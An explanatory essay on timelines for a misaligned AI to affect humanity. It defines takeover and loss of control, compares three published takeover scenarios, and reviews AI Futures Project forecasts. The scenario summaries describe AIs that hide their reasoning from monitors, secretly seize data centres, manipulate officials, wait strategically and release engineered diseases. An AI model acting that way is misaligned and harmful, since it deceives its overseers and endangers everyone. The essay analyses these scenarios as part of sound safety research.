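# How Quickly a Misaligned AI Could Affect Much of Humanity: Timelines and Deployment Assumptions

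## What is being timed, and what counts as reaching people

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many cases are harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. People who worry about catastrophe fear that a far more capable system could pursue a wrong goal of this sort in the real world, conceal what it was doing and resist attempts to shut it down.

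Takeover means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover would disempower people by definition, but people could also disempower themselves by gradually handing decisions to AI systems that never seized power. AI can also grow powerful without disempowering anybody. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but so can the patients. Counting the money or machines that AI systems control therefore does not measure how much influence humans have lost.

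Forecasts of AI catastrophe tend to give a single date, usually for the arrival of powerful AI. That leaves open how fast the AI improves afterwards and how fast its effects reach people. Forecasters call the period of improvement takeoff, and measure it from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task). An early arrival or a fast takeoff doesn't have to mean that the effects spread quickly. Powerful AI might arrive next year, become superintelligent within months, and still take a decade to change anything for a subsistence farmer, or it might arrive in 2045 and transform that farmer's life within a week.

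The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same separation when it discusses jobs. It distinguishes how capable AI eventually becomes, how quickly it improves and how quickly firms adopt it, and notes that institutional friction, integration work and cost can slow adoption even while capabilities advance rapidly. A new product affects an office only after somebody buys it, but a misaligned AI attempting a takeover might affect people who never adopted it.

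### The outcomes people have in mind

Nobody can say how long it will be until a catastrophe without first specifying which catastrophe they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people survive, perhaps in great numbers, but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it, possibly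 while staying healthy and rich. The endpoints can overlap and come in no fixed order, so extinction could occur without a prior collapse.

Two of these definitions contain the word "permanent", which makes them hard to date. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that a failure to recover by a particular year does not prove that recovery is impossible. Forecasters who want a question with a definite answer end up using extreme thresholds. One forecasting study, described by Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines "unrecoverable collapse" as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years without a break. The definition is precise, but nobody alive today could check whether it had been met. In practice, a forecaster can date the loss, but showing that it is permanent takes a separate argument about why nobody could undo it.

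"Loss of control", the phrase that governments and AI companies mostly use, has a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even in the impossible cases humanity might survive, marginalised indefinitely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether the loss must be irrecoverable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly require this. A forecaster using the European definition could reasonably give an earlier date than one using the *International AI Safety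 Report*'s, while expecting exactly the same events.

Stix and colleagues propose grading cases instead, by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Deviations, the lowest grade, cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be; extinction would be an example. This grading suits a question about speed because it defines severity partly by the number of people affected. But Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, and it may well be the outcome that reaches everybody first.

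### Counting the people reached

The share reached is the fraction of the world's people whom AI affects in a specified way. Four ways matter here: using AI, living under institutions that govern through it (such as a court, tax office or army that takes its decisions from an AI system), being harmed by it, and dying because of it.

Death implies harm, but otherwise each of these can happen to a person without the others. A herder who has never owned a phone lives under AI government if the ministry that allots grazing land does whatever its software recommends, and a war that an AI started could kill that herder. Somebody else might use AI daily for forty years without being harmed.

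For each sense, four thresholds are useful: a tenth of humanity, half, 95% and everyone. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.3 billion, in line with the United Nations projection reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, but the difference is too small to matter for estimates of this kind. Using 8.3 billion, a tenth is 830 million people, half is 4.15 billion, and 95% is just under 7.9 billion.

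That last figure leaves out 415 million people, more than the population of the United States. If deaths are being measured, going from 95% to everyone could be the hardest part. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that human populations live far apart, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and could in some places adapt after the institutions around them had gone. Killing the survivors would take some further mechanism beyond whatever killed most people. If control of government is being measured, the last few per cent might be easy to reach, since a state that hands its decisions to an AI does so for its remote villages as well as its capital.

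Forecasters have to state both what they mean by "reach" and what share of humanity must be reached. "AI will reach a tenth of humanity within two years" could mean that a tenth of people will use AI phone apps, or that AI will kill a tenth of people. One large forecasting tournament used a similar threshold to define catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

### Four intervals

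The time from the arrival of powerful AI to an effect on some share of humanity can be split into four intervals. The split is only a way to compare estimates based on different assumptions, and none of the cited authors proposes it in this form.

The first interval is the rise in capability, from AI that can automate AI research to AI that can do whatever the scenario requires, which may be less than superintelligence. The second is the time the AI needs to gain access and positions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the relevant factors: how critical the systems an AI touches are, which channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI agent with a cloud computing account can set up new computing resources, unlike a customer service chatbot. The third interval is physical build-up, the construction of the robots, factories and power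 supplies an AI would need to act without human labor. The fourth is the spread of the effect from the first person it touches to the chosen share of humanity.

Deliberate waiting fits none of the four. An AI that could act today might wait until its chances improved, and how long it waited would depend on its strategy and on what it expected humans to do. Stix and colleagues call the conditions in which this could happen a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Society could remain in that state for years without any visible sign of a problem.

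Adding up separate estimates for each interval is usually a mistake, because the intervals can overlap. Companies install this year's AI while laboratories train next year's. People may build robot factories for ordinary commercial reasons long before any AI has a use of its own for them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that some steps in their chain of events may happen at the same time, and that a pathway may start partway through the chain.

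Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the rise in capability takes two years, access three, build-up four and spread one. End to end, that makes ten years. Now suppose that capability and access both start in year 0, that build-up starts in year 1 and finishes in year 5, and that the effect spreads during the last of those years. The total is five. In general, if interval $i$ starts at time $s_i$ and lasts $d_i$, the total is

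$$T = \max_i (s_i + d_i) - \min_i s_i$$

or in words, the latest finish minus the earliest start. If there are no pauses, the total lies somewhere between the longest single interval and the sum of all four. With pauses it can exceed the sum.

Shortening one interval also may not shorten the total time. In the five-year example, cutting access from three years to one changes nothing, because the factories still take until year 5. So even if businesses are adopting AI at record speed, that shortens the time to catastrophe only if another step had to wait for adoption. An interval can also be zero, as the four-year build-up would be if an AI could do what it wanted with existing machines and human labour.

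### The point of no return

All of this concerns when the effects arrive, which may not be the most important thing to time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to care about is when it becomes too late to change course, which might come years before any AI holds political power.

Kokotajlo's first example is a superhuman AI that is still "in its box", cut off from the world. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. On this account the outcome is already settled, though the AI has no position or factory, has hurt nobody, and might still need years to complete its conquest. The point of no return comes before build-up and spread, and arguably before access too. In another example there is no superhuman AI, but weak, narrow systems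 have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

The date of a point of no return depends on whose ability to act is being considered. Kokotajlo defines it as the day when "AI risk reducers", a small group, lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. Governments acting together could order data centres shut, which no group of researchers can do. If the point of no return is instead when humans in general could no longer regain control, it comes later, and some of Kokotajlo's examples may not qualify. For example, voters who reject a slowdown one year can change their minds after a bad accident the next. The boxed AI is a more convincing example, though it also assumes that nobody could stop the rival projects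 in time. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline over several years rather than end on a single day.

### A hard case: ten good years under AI rule

Suppose an AI takes control of every government on Earth and keeps it for ten years. Its developers didn't intend this, so it is misaligned in the sense used here. Under its rule, incomes rise, people become healthier, and nobody dies because of it. How fast did it reach humanity?

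| What counts | When it happens in this case |
|---|---|
| Living under AI government | The first day, for everyone |
| Loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it | The first day, if taking power back would have been extremely costly or impossible |
| Harm, including the loss of political freedom | The first day, for everyone who had such freedom |
| Harm to life, health or property only | Never |
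| Death | Never |
| Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it | Never, if humans have power back after ten years |
| Point of no return | Possibly before the first day; never, if humans could have taken power back at any time |

The two rows on harm reflect a dispute among philosophers. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does, as a kind owner can with a pet. For Sparrow, the ten good years are a disaster from the start unless people can effectively contest the AI's decisions and remove it from power. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

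Bales's categories help to show what the two disagree about. Bales divides disempowerment into domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the ability to build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humans lose their say over where civilisation goes). The prosperous decade involves no incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is total if the AI sets civilisation's direction as well as running the ministries. Whether there is domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales cites one view that power must be exercised for people's benefit and a looser one that people need only benefit from it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would add that a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A family in this world can successfully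 plan a business or a child's education, but the same people, as citizens, cannot choose a foreign policy.

For timing, it makes sense to record the AI's rule under "government" and keep "harm" for concrete losses such as injury, hunger, poverty or imprisonment. Sparrow's objection is then still counted, as 100% on day one, and the harm figures do not depend on who is right about Pettit.

The permanence row is the easiest to get wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a finite interruption of control does not count as permanent disempowerment, so if humans recover their influence in year ten, the endpoint was never reached. If the AI stays in control, the endpoint was reached on the day the last realistic means of restoring human influence disappeared, which could have been the first day. Someone living in year five could not tell from what they saw which case they were in.

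### Which routes need wide deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, either internally (inside the company that built it) or publicly. Some routes to catastrophe require more public deployment than others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which human control erodes because people widely come to rely on AI for important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. The passive route needs wide uptake almost by definition, though uptake by ministries, banks and employers matters more than the number of people chatting with an assistant. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and others on this kind of gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, the culture and the state could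 each drift away from human preferences. They also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI has disrupted the arrangements people relied on. Kokotajlo's persuasion example also needs wide reach, but the people it reaches are an audience and need not use an AI product themselves.

An active takeover could start from internal deployment alone. It requires capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a setting with enough access. An AI company's own research systems could provide that setting before the public had heard of the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a world in which one to five companies each run a million copies of each of their one to three top AIs. Something like ten minds would then decide almost everything. The AIs would need positions where many decisions are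 made, but the public would not have to adopt them.

Deliberate release falls between these routes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that humans intentionally release highly agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act on their own. One such release might be enough to affect much of humanity, so the number of users the day before would give no warning of it.

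## Three published scenarios, timed step by step

Three stories published in 2025 describe an AI catastrophe from start to finish, with dates or intervals for nearly every step up to the death of most people. Each involves a misaligned AI inside a leading AI company and an engineered disease. They differ on whether people have to adopt the AI first, and on whether superintelligence comes before or after the deaths.

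### A handover that people choose

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe an invented company called OpenBrain that uses each of its AIs to help build the next. They wrote two endings, which branch off from one decision in October 2027. In the "race" ending OpenBrain presses on:

- March 2027: OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.
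- July 2027: OpenBrain sells the public a cheaper and weaker version.
- September 2027: a new model, Agent-4, outdoes every human at AI research. It is misaligned, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
- October 2027: a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
- November 2027: OpenBrain puts the successor, Agent-5, to work inside the company.
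- December 2027: superintelligence arrives. This is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.
- Mid-2028: OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public.
- End of 2028: special economic zones in America and China turn out a million robots a month.
- 2029: the two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, supposedly as a peace deal. In fact it is a bargain between two misaligned AIs.
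- Mid-2030: the joint AI releases an engineered disease. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

The superhuman coder appears about 39 months before the mass death. Getting from there to superintelligence takes nine months. The remaining 30 months come after people have lost their last plausible chance to prevent the catastrophe, so dating it by the first deaths would place it two and a half years too late.

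In AI 2027, the AI spends some of the 30 months building the robots and factories it needs before it can do without people, and some of them waiting for better odds. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because humans could still probably "pull the plug". The joint AI of 2029 also waits "unusually long (by human standards)", because every month of consolidation improves its odds. When it finally acts, the immediate reason is that people occupy land it wants to build on. AI 2027 doesn't separate the waiting from the building, so it gives no figure for how soon the AI could have won without waiting.

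In AI 2027, public uptake plays almost no part in the loss of control. When humans lose their last chance to stay in control, ordinary people can't yet buy Agent-5. Only OpenBrain's staff, senior members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders have it, and nearly all of them talk to it for hours a day. The public has a useful but weaker model from July. A tenth of Americans count an AI as a close friend, but 60% disapprove of OpenBrain.

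The same small group gives the AI its autonomy. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, then lets Agent-5 run most of the company. Generals who dislike taking humans out of the loop accept it once Agent-5 persuades them that China is building terrible new weapons. Investors put trillions of dollars into the economic zones, and workers who have lost their jobs build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. AI 2027 suggests the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

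Human resistance comes early in the scenario. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and China offers large concessions for a treaty. Two committee members could have stopped the use of Agent-4 by voting the other way. After that, people have less and less to object to, because the AI is curing diseases and ending poverty. The Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it.

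The scenario's weakest assumption is probably how quickly the armed forces embrace AI. In late 2026, the US Defense Department is integrating AI slowly because of its procurement rules, but by 2028 it is rushing a superintelligence into the military. Fear of China has to account for the whole change, and if it had only half that effect, the timeline would be longer than 30 months.

Events have run behind the dates in *AI 2027*. It presents its scenario as a best guess, but 2027 was only the most likely year in the forecasts behind it. The median dates were later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the forecast was moved back by another year and a half. The gaps between the steps have therefore held up better than the dates, though they are rough too. *AI 2027* says it is plausible that the progress it describes for 2027 could go up to five times faster or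 slower. The nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence could then be anything from under two months to almost four years. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the total time would range from about 32 to 75 months.

### A takeover that does not wait for adoption

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) presents a much faster scenario. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls it a "worst nightmare", chosen from futures that seem disturbingly plausible. Clymer also says it is "not a prediction" and doesn't expect AI to progress this fast or be this hard to control.

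In one scenario, an AI called U3 is writing almost all the code at its company, OpenEye, by October 2025. Over the winter it reaches 100 times the research speed of human experts, and its reasoning becomes impossible to read. In March 2026 it secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres, and copies of it then spread to Israel, China and Russia. In July it tricks the United States and China into a war. Two weeks into the war, an engineered disease appears in 30 cities. When 20% of the world's people are dead, the toll is expected to reach 50% two weeks later. In January 2027, 3% of people are still alive.

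On a world population of 8.3 billion, that is about 250 million people. The scenario reaches this point 15 months after the arrival of the AI that writes nearly all the code, and about ten months after the seizure of the data centres. The deaths then stop because U3 has kept what Clymer calls "a grain of morality", and it houses the survivors comfortably under glass domes. More than 95% of people have died, and everyone left alive lives under U3's rule.

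Some of the dates in Clymer's scenario conflict. Clymer dates the start of the disease both to June 2026 and to two weeks after the start of a war that begins in July. Late July is more likely, because U3 starts its preparations in March and needs about four months. In the closing lines, survivors go over every day "before September 2026", as if the disaster began then. Depending on which date is right, the disease takes between four and seven months to kill 97% of humanity. U3 also needs "a few months" after March to assemble its hidden computers around the world, but Clymer describes it as already hiding in them in early 2026. The plot still works despite these inconsistencies, but its intervals aren't accurate to the nearest month.

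The public gets an assistant called Nova instead of U3. Nova is good enough to replace nearly all knowledge workers, but OpenEye deliberately slows it down. The United States and China agree not to deploy anything much more capable than Nova, except for military and some small-scale research uses. Robots are still rare, with one for every million humans.

Restrictions like these might have delayed the handover in *AI 2027*, but here they gain no time. Rival AIs are getting stronger, so U3 can't wait for presidents to put it in charge of armies or for chief executives to put it at the centre of the economy. It looks for a route that needs neither, and slow adoption is part of the reason it turns to violence. The adoption that has happened does help U3 hire people, because Nova has made working for an AI no longer seem strange. The people it hires don't realise what they are working on.

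U3 meets more resistance than in *AI 2027*, but most of it comes too late. Ten thousand people protest in Washington. Other companies' AIs warn that OpenEye's lie detectors don't work, and one accuses U3 outright, but officials assume the lagging companies just want to slow OpenEye down. Once the disease has spread, U3 offers medicine in exchange for surrender. Russia accepts. America and China refuse and fight on with what they have left, and for a while U3 seems to be losing.

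### Deaths first, superintelligence later

The third scenario fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the time between steps.

In this scenario, the company Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. During that night Sable starts thinking in ways its monitors can't recognise, and settles on a plan. Days later Galvanic releases it to corporate customers. Sable spends two months gathering money and helpers. After another three months its main worry is competing AI, so it sabotages rival companies. Shortly afterwards an engineered disease breaks out, and within six months a tenth of humanity is dead. A year after that the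 disease returns in people who had been treated, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the workers who have died. After another year, three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own mind well enough to rewrite it, and becomes superintelligent. Within about a week it has built molecular factories, whose successors may double every hour. Nobody survives, though the guide gives no date for the last death.

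The stated intervals add up to 35 months, which fits the three years if the sabotage is quick. Sable has killed a tenth of humanity about a year after the release, while still well short of superintelligence. It becomes superintelligent roughly two years later, so the interval from superintelligence to these deaths is negative. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes 30 months before the mass death.

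In *AI 2027* people hand over the economy because things are going well, but in the book they do it because of a deadly disease. Doctors need Sable's smaller version to design treatments, so every suitable chip in the world goes to running it, and opposition to automation disappears because so many workers have died. Businesses are the first users, then the public, then everybody at once.

Hardly anyone in the story knows there is a threat, so few people fight Sable. A few military laboratories stay out of its reach because they are cut off from outside networks. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think better preparation would change much. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's website, they write that protecting the world against even the most foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and that it "almost surely wouldn't work".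 They also think it makes no real difference whether one AI or several carry out the plan.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects to how the story starts. Sable has an unusual ability to get much smarter as it runs on more chips, all working as one mind. In *Book Review* (2025), Alexander calls this a deus ex machina because it turns a world of many AIs improving over years into one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous overnight. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate forecasters on exactly this point. Alexander argues that if they think such a jump is likely, they should have spent more time defending it. A video retelling by AI in Context suggests that the rest of the plot can work without Sable's unusual ability. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's Sable runs as many separate copies and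 reasons in words, like a scaled-up version of current models.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the pace was a choice, made to give readers "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the overnight run straight to superintelligence. The authors consider this faster version entirely plausible, and it would remove nearly all of the three years.

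Yudkowsky's best-known statement about speed is older and much more extreme. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) says that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would be "at least as deadly" as a world where everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". The sentence is strictly about deadliness, but Yudkowsky did have a longer sequence of events in mind. A comment by Yudkowsky from an earlier discussion describes an AI that hides every hostile act while its chance of success climbs from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and only then strikes everyone at once, so that no human has time to respond. The single second covers only the spread of the harm, and the hidden preparation before it could last for years.

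AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that killed everyone too soon would also kill itself. Its chips last perhaps five to seven years, and it needs people to make replacements and run the power stations. It could practise doing those jobs first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. A commenter agreed that the AI would have to wait, but thought the interesting question was how long.

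In two of the three stories, the AI stays within this limit. The joint AI in *AI 2027* has a complete robot economy before it kills anyone, and Sable keeps most people alive while it still needs them. Clymer's U3 takes the risk of killing 97% of humanity while it has few robots, and it relies on human recruits for years afterwards. Robots don't outnumber its human workers until 2031. A commenter on the story doubted that 3% of the population could keep the necessary industry running.

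### The three side by side

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its authors call it | Their best guess at the time | A "worst nightmare", not a prediction | A deliberately slow illustration, not a prediction |
| Rise in capability | 9 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 5 months from writing nearly all the code to escaping all monitoring | One night to form a plan; 3 years to superintelligence |
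| Access and positions | About 8 months from internal use of Agent-5 to public release | A few months, by stealth | Days to the first customers, then at least 5 months |
| Physical build-up | About 2 years, before the deaths | Hidden bases before the deaths, most industry after | Robot factories start about a year after the first tenth have died |
| Spread of harm | Hours | 4 to 7 months to 97% dead | 6 months to 10% dead; the rest over more than 2 years |
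| Deliberate waiting | Long | Little, because rival AIs are catching up | Until it no longer needs human workers |
| Who has to adopt the AI | Political and military leaders | Nobody | Businesses, then everyone in the emergency |
| Last chance of control | December 2027 | Early 2026 | Not dated |
| Share killed | Effectively everyone | 97% | Everyone |

Averaging these columns would be a mistake because the scenarios have different purposes and starting points. *AI 2027* tries to describe the most likely course of events, Clymer's story is a deliberately chosen nightmare, and the Sable story is slowed down so that readers can follow it. *AI 2027* and Clymer's story both start from an AI that does its company's coding, so their 39 and 15 months are roughly comparable. Sable's three years start from the release of an AI that already has the goal of escaping.

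The adoption row matters most to anyone who hopes that slow adoption will leave time to react. Slow adoption would help a great deal in the first scenario if ministries and armies were the slow adopters. It would not help in the second, and in the third it might help for a few months, until people became desperate.

### What a detailed story can show

A detailed scenario can show that a path is internally consistent. An author who has to fill in every month must decide who switches the AI on, who pays for the factories and what the military is doing in the meantime, and readers can then check those decisions. They can see, for example, that Clymer's scenario places June after July. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, and they found that having to be concrete gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape.

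It can't show how likely the path is. Suppose a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about one in eight. Every added detail tends to make a story more convincing and, at the same time, less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *Resources for Part II* they write that it takes only a few individually plausible choices to make any one path very unlikely.

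Their answer is that the ending can be easier to predict than the route. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths that lead to it:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i P(\text{path}_i)$$

A thousand paths with a chance of 0.09% each would add up to 90%. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that nearly all paths end in the same place, and Sable's story is only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their case must rest on the general arguments in the first part of the book. Lawfare's review judges those arguments insufficient so far, because they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism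 Forum, complains that the book offers parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence.

Even if the argument is right about the outcome, it doesn't establish the date, because different paths to the same outcome could take three years or thirty. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could open. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning suddenly produces far more general AIs. In another, progress stalls and the breakthrough comes only after a decade of tinkering. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until one day the AIs could push humans aside if they tried.

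Alexander also considers how a sceptic could use the same arithmetic to argue that the danger is distant. The sceptic adds up the years until AI is smarter than people, then the years until it spreads through the economy, then the years until it overcomes humanity's head start. If these delays are long enough, the danger might be a century off. Alexander finds this objection reasonable, but thinks it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 or 10% chance of the worst case within ten years. That figure is a judgement, not a calculation, but it has some support. A person who expects each delay to be long usually accepts some chance that it will be short, and if one delay is short, the others may well be too. For example, an AI that sped up research could also speed up robotics.

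The three stories are also not independent evidence. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired the piece. All three stories also assume that the AI thinks in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

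Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a decent forecasting record. In a scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted AIs that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But those predictions were about the AI industry, and predictions about what a superintelligence would do can't be tested yet. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, which includes all 30 months between superintelligence and mass death. It compares guessing the strategy of the later AIs to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

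The computer scientist Boaz Barak declines to give dates in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), saying that the 2030 of the title could as well be 2035 or 2040. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable because it depends less on a sudden jump. He nevertheless thinks *AI 2027* is less likely than he once did, because today's models misbehave in ways close to their assigned task, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its spirit, rather than secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that changed, Barak would expect warning signs. Those signs might not appear in Clymer's scenario, where U3 controls the results of every safety experiment.

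If things go badly, Barak guesses the result will be a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one version, people blame AI for job losses, and an AI-assisted terrorist attack frightens the US government into stopping companies from releasing new models to the public. The best AIs then work only inside the laboratories and for national security. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and humans on one side start a war while they think they are ahead.

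## How long AI takes to become powerful enough, and what delay adds

*AI 2027* allows nine months for AI to go from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, chose a number because the story needed one, and has since tried to calculate it. It released a mathematical model of AI progress in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts three times. By November 2026, its forecasters thought AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

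### A loop that may or may not explode

The model is based on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, describes this loop in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview.

A loop like this doesn't have to keep speeding up, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. As an invented example, suppose AI's research ability takes 12 months to double the first time. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 80% as long as the one before, but 26 years if each took 20% longer. Nobody knows the true ratio between successive doubling times, so forecasters who agree about the loop can still disagree widely about dates.

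The AI Futures Model measures capability in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable AI without the latest improvements in software. Effective compute grows when a company buys more chips or finds better algorithms. The main inputs are the growth of computing power, the growth of human research staff, and the help that AI gives through writing code and "research taste". Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

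The forecasters use the model to date four milestones:

- Automated coder: an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.
- Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
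- Superintelligence.

Dating the first milestone is simplest if one looks at how much AI speeds up programmers. In its update of August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumes that the speed-up factor $u$, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If $D$ is the doubling time, the wait for an automated coder is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u_{\text{coder}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. These estimates imply that an automated coder would arrive after $5 \log_2 19$ months, or about 21 months, in May 2028.

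The inputs are uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of about 4, but this is probably an overestimate. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to 2030, while a doubling time of 3.6 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest, would move it to late 2027.

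A reader of the update made the more basic objection that making human programmers 20 times faster doesn't show that AI could work without them, since multiplying zero human output by 20 still gives zero. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task, including those that humans still do better. This assumption seems reasonable, but it concerns the last few tasks AI would learn, and the speed-up figures mostly reflect the earlier ones.

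The project has two other methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on the length of the tasks AI can complete. In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

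### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Part of the change came from new models handling longer coding tasks than the forecasters had expected. They cut their estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the requirements for an automated coder. Kokotajlo had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but reduced this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

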